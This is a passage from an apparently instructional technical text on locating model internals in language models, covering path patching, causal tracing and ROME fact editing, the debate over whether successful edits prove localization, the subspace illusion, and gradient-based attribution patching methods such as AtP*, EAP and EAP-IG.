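The more the logit difference changes from the first pass to the last, the more important the connection is. Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute in the third pass, so a connection they call "direct" may still run through an MLP block.

Wang and colleagues used the method to map how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the sentences about John and Mary. Their second prompt replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which makes this a form of noising. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching three heads, called the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Patching the two heads that work against the right answer raised it. They then made the name movers the receiver and found four heads that steer the name movers'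 attention. By working backwards, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads.

They also used ordinary patching to find out what the four steering heads pass on. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from sentences with different names in the same order reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Using outputs from sentences with the first two names swapped reduced it to −0.99, and the model then favoured the wrong name. The position of the repeated name therefore mattered more than the name itself. The same approach could show which part of a component's information leads to an error, if the researcher can find prompts that change one part at a time.

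Testing connections takes more computation than testing components. Pythia-1b has 7,680 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair needs two separate passes. Testing connections can also still produce cross-sections. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the answer. But if the researcher starts with a correct run and corrupts everything else, the model still gives the answer only if the connection from the head to the neuron is also left intact.

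Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. The researcher keeps the original input on the routes hypothesized to matter and feeds a different input to all the others. If only the hypothesized routes matter, the output should hardly change.

One test of this kind examined a well-known account of how models repeat text, which attention patterns had made plausible. In this account, a model can complete the name after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" because one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head, called an induction head, finds what followed the earlier "N" and copies it. In a two-layer model, the routes in this simple account explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised the figure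 to 49%.

### Searching for sets of components

Even after patching every component separately, researchers cannot predict the effect of patching several together. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell by more when they replaced only the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The effects of separate heads can cancel, overlap or strengthen one another, so the most influential set need not consist of the heads with the highest individual scores.

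Testing every set of components is infeasible, since there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose 10 heads out of 144. The alternative that takes the least compute is to test each component once, rank them by score and keep the highest. A greedy search adds one component at a time and retests all the remaining ones after each addition. With N components and a set of size S, ranking takes N patched runs per prompt and greedy search takes roughly N × S.

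Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replaced this trial and error with gradient descent. They use "causal tracing" as a name for patching in general. Their method gives each component a weight m between 0 and 1 and mixes two activations:

activation used = (1 − m) × activation in the current run + m × activation from the other prompt

Each component has a weight, where 0 leaves the component alone and 1 patches it fully. All weights start at 0.5, and the method adjusts them to increase the effect on the output. One penalty pushes the weights towards 0 to keep the set of patched components small, and another discourages values between 0 and 1. Both penalties grow during the search, which stops once few enough weights exceed 0.5. Each step adjusts every weight at once, so the number of steps does not depend directly on the number of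 components.

Yan and colleagues tested attention heads in five models of the GPT-2 family, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using two sets of sentences about gender and occupations. One prompt reads "The technician told the customer that she", and the other has "he" instead. They measured the relative change in the odds of an anti-stereotypical continuation against a stereotypical one. In the GPT-2 family, the sets of heads found by gradient descent scored about 1% to 14% higher than sets of the same size chosen by ranking. In the medium-sized GPT-2, on the smaller set of sentences, gradient descent took 1.6 minutes, ranking took 2.8 minutes, and greedy search took almost six hours but scored slightly higher.

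The gain over a single head can be even smaller. On the larger set of sentences, the best single head in the medium-sized GPT-2 scored 0.377, and the search's set of up to 38 heads scored 0.381. Results for Llama-3.2-1B were less consistent. With a tenth of its heads, the search scored higher than ranking on one set of sentences (0.752 against 0.279) but lower on the other (0.366 against 0.450).

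Li and colleagues also chose heads jointly, using a greedy search that scored removal and recovery together. Their sets scored 1% to 11% higher than sets chosen by patching one head at a time. Ranking attention heads by their individual effects therefore often gives a set nearly as influential as one found by joint search, although the two sets may contain different heads.

The differences were far larger for neurons. After prompts such as "The nurse said that", Yan and colleagues measured how much patching raised the odds of "he" against "she". Patching up to 5% of the neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 raised the odds about a hundredfold on average when ranking chose the neurons, and about 68 million times when the search chose them. In Vig and colleagues' example, changing "nurse" to "man" in the sentence itself raised the odds only about ninetyfold. A set of neurons with a far greater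 effect than the change it is supposed to explain probably pushes the model into a state that no ordinary sentence would produce. Such a result shows how far patching can drive the output, but is weak evidence about what caused the original bias. Li and colleagues' recovery score avoids this problem by penalising sets that overshoot.

For factual recall, Yan and colleagues define the measure as a drop in probability, which cannot exceed 1, but they report values above 20,000. These results can at most support a comparison between methods.

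The choice of unit also affected the search. When the method searched heads and neurons together, it selected almost only neurons, which outnumber heads by 64 to 1 in the medium-sized GPT-2 and had a stronger combined effect. Yan and colleagues therefore treated each layer's neurons (its MLP block) as a single component when they applied the method to LLaMA-13B. On prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", it then selected eight heads and two MLP blocks.

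## Causal tracing of facts, and the test by editing

GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to locate the activations that carry such facts. They then edited the model's weights there and took the edit's success as confirmation of the location. Researchers often confirm locations this way, so it matters whether a successful edit is evidence that the location is correct.

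### Three runs on one fact

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
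3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but set one activation back to its clean value and let the later layers recompute.

The effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 prompts, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, because noise of one standard deviation did too little damage for the effect of restoring an activation to be clear. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, to 8.5%.

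Restoring activations helped at two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from the activations there. The other was the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle") in the middle layers, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the drop.

The researchers then tested MLP blocks and attention separately. Restoring either in a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. The MLP effect peaked in a window centred on layer 17, but Zhang and Nanda's experiments showed that this kind of effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than to layer 17 alone.

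In a further experiment, the researchers restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but kept that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer now had almost no effect, while restoring a later layer worked nearly as well as before. The answer therefore depended on what the MLP blocks between those layers computed.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact.

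Individual facts did not always follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows". In another prompt, the model seemed to predict that a person played the piano mainly from the word "performing". The model completes all 1,000 prompts correctly, so the experiment located activations that repair damage done by noise. These need not be the activations that cause the error when a model gets a fact wrong without added noise.

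### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test their hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by changing one weight matrix. The matrix, W, converts the neuron activations of an MLP block into the block's output. ROME treats it as a lookup table, in which a pattern of neuron activations (the key) stands for the subject and the resulting output (the value) holds what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

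1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key k.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector v that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was.
3. Change the matrix so that k produces v:

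new W = W + Λuᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k and Λ = (v − Wk) / (u · k)

The matrix C records which neuron activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other stored facts small. For any activation x, the edited block adds (u · x)Λ to its old output. The edit is called "rank-one" because it depends on x only along the direction u and changes the output only along the direction Λ. When x equals k, the new output is exactly v.

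The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, their own set of false statements to insert. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one in all but a handful of cases, and on 96.4% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the false answers, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text that credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

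When the researchers tried editing different layers and tokens, edits worked best at the subject's last token. Edits at layer 18, close to the peak of the tracing effect, carried over best to reworded prompts. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

Their argument assumes that editing a fact should work best at the layer where the model stores it. The two averages agree, but this is weak support, because they could agree just as closely if edits to middle layers worked well for every fact, wherever the model stored it.

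### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption fact by fact. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. They traced each fact with a window of five layers, and for each layer kept the largest effect at any token. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and measured success by how far the probability p of the false answer rose towards 1:

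rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Contrary to the assumption, facts with a stronger trace at layer 6 tended to be slightly harder to rewrite there. The correlation between trace strength and editing success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero in most others. Edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%, even though many of the facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20.

The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores could be explained by the edited layer and by the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained.

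Average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain, and the poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But the result also held on reworded prompts, where scores had more room to vary. There, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 points. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a different localisation method that sets activations to zero. The conclusion also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where the location should have been clearest.

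### Editing tasks closer to tracing

Editing might insert a new fact without changing the old one, and then the old fact's location would not matter. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, each closer to causal tracing in some respect. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model should complete with "Spain". They edited with ROME, with MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over several layers), and by fine-tuning one or five layers. The table gives the share of variation in rewrite scores explained by the layer alone, and by the layer and the tracing effect together.

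| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning of five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer that it gave under noise | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
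| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

Fact amplification strengthens the right answer, so it is the task closest to repairing an error. Tracing added at most about one point there. The largest gain in any combination was 3.2 points, for fact forcing, a task that copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

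### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes while the model recalls it, but they consider this a separate question from where a change would be enough to alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what five or ten others have contributed. In the earlier example of the letter to Leeds that went astray in Birmingham, a clerk in Bristol could also get it there by putting it on a van to Leeds, but that would not show that the mistake had happened in Bristol.

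Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle block could store any fact would also explain why edits succeed at several layers. However, ROME worked in GPT-J from layer 1 to layer 25, a range that extends well outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues admit that their own explanation has a difficulty too. Later layers rely on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it is odd that where new information enters matters so little.

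Tracing may still help with coarser choices, such as which token to edit. It pointed to the subject's last token, and ROME works best there on average. But Hase and colleagues note that this is also a comparison of averages, and that only a test on individual facts would show whether tracing predicts the best token.

### Newer tests on facts

Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in six models and edited the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect. Yet an edit to one layer has to work across different wordings of a fact, and a few examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) suggest that the traced layer can depend heavily on wording. Tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the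 most iconic structure in".

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token, and two other localisation methods agreed closely. They then edited four layers at a time at different depths in each model and compared the success of the edits with the tracing effect. Across layers, the two had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but matched less closely in Dream. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but weren't exactly the same, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them out. The close match in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages for each layer, as Meng and colleagues had done.

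Choosing layers by tracing also brought little benefit in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which reports edits to Gemma 3, a Google model that processes images and text. Edits succeeded in 95.2% of cases at the traced layers and 94.8% at the last three layers. The traced layers scored higher on a finer test of whether the edit generalised (75.0% against 70.9%) but lower on a finer test of whether other knowledge stayed intact (17.4% against 19.8%).

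### The subspace illusion

How could an edit succeed in a block that has no part in recalling the fact? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a possible mechanism while studying a finer kind of activation patching. Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, researchers can replace only its value along one direction:

patched activation = a + (q − p)v

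Here a is the activation in the failing run, v is a direction of length 1, and p and q are the values along v in the failing run and the reference run, respectively. The hope is to find the direction that represents a property such as singular or plural, and to leave everything else unchanged.

Suppose an MLP block has only two neurons. The first has an activation of 1 after "The key to the cabinet" and −1 after "The key to the cabinets", but its output weights are zero, so it has no effect on later components. The second would add 3 to the logit difference in favour of "is" for each unit of activation, but its activation is 0 on both prompts. The block therefore has no influence on the verb in either run. Patching along the diagonal, the direction that weights both neurons equally, spreads the first neuron's difference of 2 between the runs across both neurons, adding 1 to each.

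| What is patched into the failing run | First neuron | Second neuron | Added to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| First neuron | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second neuron | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The diagonal direction | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Only the diagonal patch favours "is". It takes a difference from a neuron that has no effect and uses it to activate a neuron that is normally silent. A researcher searching for any direction that corrects the verb would find this one and might wrongly conclude that the model uses the block to choose between "is" and "are".

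This can happen in real MLP blocks because many dimensions of their neuron activity don't affect the output. In the small GPT-2, a block has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that such misleading directions probably exist in any unused MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

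They tested this on the sentences about John and Mary, using the MLP block in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They used gradient descent to train a direction so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names were swapped. The patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by 46.7%. When they dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction was 13.5%. Patching the block's whole activation instead increased the difference by 8%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

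In the residual stream after the same layer, by contrast, patching along a trained direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough that the model favoured the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name movers cannot read, and patching the whole residual stream gave a reduction of 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, through which all the information at a position has to pass, and also checking them by other means.

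### From patches to edits

The same mechanism can change the facts a model states. Makelov and colleagues could make GPT-2 XL complete one statement with the answer to another, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower, by patching one direction in an MLP block. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, or when they patched the whole activation.

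Like a ROME edit, a patch of this kind adds a fixed vector to the block's output, scaled according to the activation along one direction. Makelov and colleagues proved that every such patch has a rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token. Conversely, a slightly more general form of the patch closely reproduced ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the part of these patches that cannot affect the output, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

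This could explain Hase and colleagues' result, because ROME can create a new route through a block whether or not the model stored the fact there. Makelov and colleagues do not regard this as a defect in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model. However, a successful edit does not show that the fact was in the edited layer.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Some of the researchers who had developed the training method for finding directions disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argued that the test of removing the ineffective part also rejects genuine directions. They took their example from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It is a small network that copies its input x to three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and then calculates

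output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The third unit carries the signal. But raising it by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of the third unit has a part that cannot affect the output. Removing that part eliminates 80% of the effect, so patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues expect most genuine directions to have such a part, because activations naturally vary in ways that later weights don't pass on to the output.

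They also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in layer 8 shifted the logit difference by almost half but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference in advance, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on one pair of facts without testing it on others, so its success showed little about how the model recalls facts in general.

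Wu and colleagues' example shows that the removal test is not enough to expose a misleading direction, but it does not explain why patching the whole MLP block failed to move the answer in the intended direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that this could happen if the block contained two real signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be true of every such block. Wu and colleagues also found almost no information in the MLP blocks about the order of the names, and traced that information mainly to the attention heads in layer 8. The two groups therefore largely agree on where the information is, but disagree about what a successful patch elsewhere means.

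### Edits at random locations

If a successful edit is evidence for a location, the same kind of edit should fail at random locations. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this for truthfulness, using Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. An earlier method had used probes that distinguished true answers from false ones to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Adding a fixed direction to the outputs of these heads made the model's answers more truthful.

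Wang and Veitch selected 16 heads at random, calculated directions for them in the same way, and repeated this 16 times. The heads chosen by the probes did far better, but this does not necessarily confirm the location. The probes and the directions came from the same activations, so heads with poor probes may have received poor directions.

The researchers therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained a rank-one change to the weights of those heads to make true answers more probable than false ones. At the 16 heads chosen by the probes, this worked about as well as applying the same training to attention heads throughout the model. It was often just as effective at the random heads. When the researchers edited one head at a time, five of 24 randomly picked heads matched the result of training throughout the model, and the probes had not performed well on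 any of those five.

The heads chosen by the probes did keep a small advantage when the model ranked given answers instead of writing its own, so they may have some connection with what the model knows. Wang and Veitch warn that this is not rigorous evidence either.

### What a successful repair proves

A successful repair shows that the change was sufficient to correct the error, but not that the error arose at that location or that a repair elsewhere would have failed. The more freely the researcher could choose the change, the weaker the evidence about location. Optimisation can find a vector that corrects the answer from almost any location, as ROME and the random heads demonstrate. Copying a component's whole activation from a reference run gives stronger evidence, because the model produced that value and nobody chose it for its effect. In either case, it helps to try the same repair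 at other locations.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) applied several of these checks to an error that models make without added noise. Models had to carry out a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" on a list of three items, and they often asked which draft the user meant, although only one fitted. In five models, the researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model would ask or act, then changed the activation along the probe's direction just before the reply. This turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, on requests not used to choose the layer or the strength of the change. Changes along random directions corrected at most one case in 74.

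That is good evidence that the direction matters, but the change was larger than the difference between a typical run in which the model asks and one in which it acts. When the researchers moved the activation only to its average value in runs where the model acted, they corrected 12% to 20% of the errors in four models and 75% in the fifth. In the first four, most of the effect therefore came from pushing the activation beyond its usual value in successful runs.

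The researchers then tried to make the repair permanent, either by retraining weights only in the layers they had located or by ordinary training on the same data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the localised repair met all the criteria they had set in advance, while ordinary training damaged the model's ability to ask for clarification when a request really was ambiguous. In three other models, ordinary training worked better and the localised repair failed, in a different way each time. In the fifth, Phi-4, the localised repair passed or failed depending on the random seed. Zavattari and colleagues had also written down a rule to predict which models would benefit from a localised repair. The rule failed on the first new model, and a revised version failed as well.

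## Gradient-based estimates of which components mattered

Patching components one at a time soon becomes too slow in large models. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024). Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients and run real patches only on the most promising components.

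### Attribution patching

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the activation changes slightly. A backward pass, the procedure that also tells a training algorithm how to adjust the weights, computes this rate for every activation at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses these rates to estimate what patching would do. For the error after "The key to the cabinets", the method has four steps:

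1. Run the model on the reference prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the failing prompt and store every activation.
3. Make one backward pass through the failing run to get the gradient of the logit difference for every activation.
4. For each component, calculate

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient of the measure

Here the original activation comes from the failing run and the replacement from the reference run. The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at the starting point. When the activation is a vector, the researcher multiplies the change in each entry by the matching entry of the gradient and adds the results. If a head's output is (1, 2) in the failing run and (3, 1) in the reference run, and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) =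 2.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. Patching every neuron in Pythia-1b at one position takes 131,074 forward passes. Nanda calculates that, for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, the procedure is about 30,000 times faster than patching for testing every head at every position.

The steps above estimate the effect of denoising. To estimate the effect of noising, researchers take the gradient in the reference run and use the failing run's activations as replacements. If the network were linear, the two estimates would have the same size.

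Nanda compared the estimates with the results of real patches in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. The estimates were accurate for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, and a linear approximation is good only for small ones. The model also rescales the residual stream before each component uses it, which makes the effect even less linear. The method works best on small components, where exhaustive patching takes longest.

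Because the estimates are linear, the score of an attention layer is the sum of the scores of its heads. Real effects often don't add up this way, as in the AND and OR circuits, so the estimates can't be relied on to predict what happens when several components change together.

### When the gradient is zero

Suppose the measure equals min(a, 1), where a is an activation, so it rises with a up to 1 and then stays flat. Replacing an activation of 3 with 0 lowers the measure from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. But the gradient at 3 is 0 because the curve is flat there, so attribution patching estimates a change of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 for a component that accounts for the whole output.

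The estimate can also be too large. If the activation is 0 and the replacement is 3, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 3, but the true change is 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a remedy called integrated gradients, originally to score a network's inputs. It uses the average gradient along the straight path between the two values:

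integrated-gradients effect = (replacement − original) × average gradient along the path

As the activation falls from 3 to 0, the gradient is 0 until the activation reaches 1, then 1 for the rest of the path. The part from 1 to 0 is a third of the path, so the average gradient is 1/3 and the estimated effect is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points at 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, only the last has a gradient of 1, so the estimate is −0.6. Ten points, from 3 down to 0.3, give −0.9.

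When several inputs change together, their scores add up exactly to the change in the output. Sekhon (2017) lists this property as completeness in the slides *Axiomatic Attribution of Neural Networks*. The method takes extra computation because every point on the path needs its own gradient. If each component also has its own path, the amount of computation again grows with the number of components.

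### Two ways to miss a component

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that have large true effects but that attribution patching ranks low. These errors matter more than overestimates, because researchers can catch an overestimate by actually patching the component, but they won't patch a component they have already ruled out based on its estimate.

One cause is an attention weight that is already close to its maximum. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head can read only two positions and scores one 8 points above the other. The higher-scoring position gets 99.97% of the attention, and the gradient is almost zero because the weight can hardly rise further. If a patch reverses the scores, the weight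 drops to 0.03%, but the linear estimate predicts a drop of only about half a percentage point.

The correction recalculates the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the logit difference directly but subtracts 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −10 instead of −9, the estimated total is 0. Kramár and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-12B. Of the three most serious misses they highlighted, two were neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects.

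To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When they block the layer that subtracts 9, the neuron's estimate rises from 0 to 10, so its average is above zero. They call this step GradDrop and the method with both corrections AtP*.

They judged each method by how much computation it needed to find the components with the largest true effects, counting the real patches needed to confirm them. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, such as patching components in random order or in groups. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts being compared were unrelated passages of text, so it may also help locate errors that have no closely matched reference prompt.

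AtP* improved further on attribution patching. For attention components, most of the gain on a pair of prompts about cities and countries came from correcting the attention weights. GradDrop moved several badly underrated neurons up the ranking, but its extra backward passes increased the average amount of computation in some comparisons. It also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation depends heavily on the particular pair. GradDrop may therefore be worth the extra computation for someone investigating a single failing run.

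AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also devised a check. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the results with and without each component. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they may have missed. The check assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions between components could make the limit wrong.

### How far off the estimates are

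Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching across 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error of the estimate by the range of true effects. The resulting ratio was 15% to 22% on sentences with two names and 42% to 69% on recall of facts.

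The tests on facts replaced one token with a random one, which may disturb the model more than swapping a name does. But the task about years also used random tokens, and its errors ranged from 7% to 44%, so random replacement is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

A researcher who only needs to know which components to patch can tolerate errors in the estimated effect sizes if the ranking is right. In GPT-2 small, the 20 heads ranked highest by the estimate on the two-name task included 19 of the true top 20. The missing head, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small.

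Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change. How sharply the curve bends at the patched component itself was almost unrelated to it (a correlation of 0.04). They therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the replacement minus the original activation, and H contains the second derivatives of the measure, which describe how the gradient changes. The correction takes one more backward pass for each component. It would fail on min(a, 1), because the second derivative at a = 3 is also zero. Dividing the path into several steps and correcting each one helps for the same reason as in integrated gradients.

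Correcting in five steps reduced the error on the two-name task in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4%. Correcting in a single step can increase the error, as it did on the same task in Pythia-410m, from 22% to 47%. On facts, even five steps left errors of 32% to 64%.

Integrated gradients with ten points did no better on facts in the three models where Zhang and Wang could run it. This is puzzling because averaging gradients along a component's own path should become exact with enough points. Either the measure changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimates and the patched runs differ in some other way.

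They estimate that running integrated gradients on every head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. To save computation, they suggest correcting only components whose added term is large compared with the original estimate. On Pythia-410m, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although most flagged estimates were acceptable.

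*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes another method, which patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the other components.

### Scoring connections

The same estimate works for the connections between components, which researchers call edges. The small GPT-2 has 32,491 connections among its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores them all after two forward passes and one backward pass:

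score of a connection = (sender's replacement output − its original output) × gradient at the receiver's input

Averaged over their tasks, EAP matched circuits that researchers had already mapped better than earlier automated methods did.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argued in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that a circuit should be faithful as well as match known circuits. A circuit is faithful if the model behaves the same when every connection outside the circuit carries activations from the second prompt. The circuits EAP finds can fail this test badly if they lack one essential connection. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP underrated the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP block, and its circuits reproduced none of the model's preference for the right verb until they contained 1,000 connections.

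Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG. They mix the token vectors of the two prompts in five proportions, run the model on each mixture, and average the gradients. All connections share these five runs, so larger numbers of connections don't require more runs. But EAP-IG loses the guarantee of completeness for components, because an activation deep in the network may not move in a straight line when the input does.

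EAP-IG also allows KL divergence as the measure. Plain EAP can't use it, because a run's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP on all six tasks they tried. When the task was to recall which country a capital belongs to, the EAP-IG circuits recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance at every size. On the sentences with two names, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% when the measure was the logit difference, while circuits based on real patches quickly exceeded 80%.

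The reason for the improvement is less clear. EAP-IG scores correlated better with the effects of real patches (above 0.8 on every task), but their errors were not consistently smaller. The rankings agreed better with real patching only among roughly the top 50 connections. That may be enough to explain the improvement, since small circuits are built from the top-ranked connections.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

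Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the components of each earlier layer. Researchers designed it to find which pixels made an image classifier choose a label, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score attention heads. The shares in every layer should add up to the same total, a principle called conservation.

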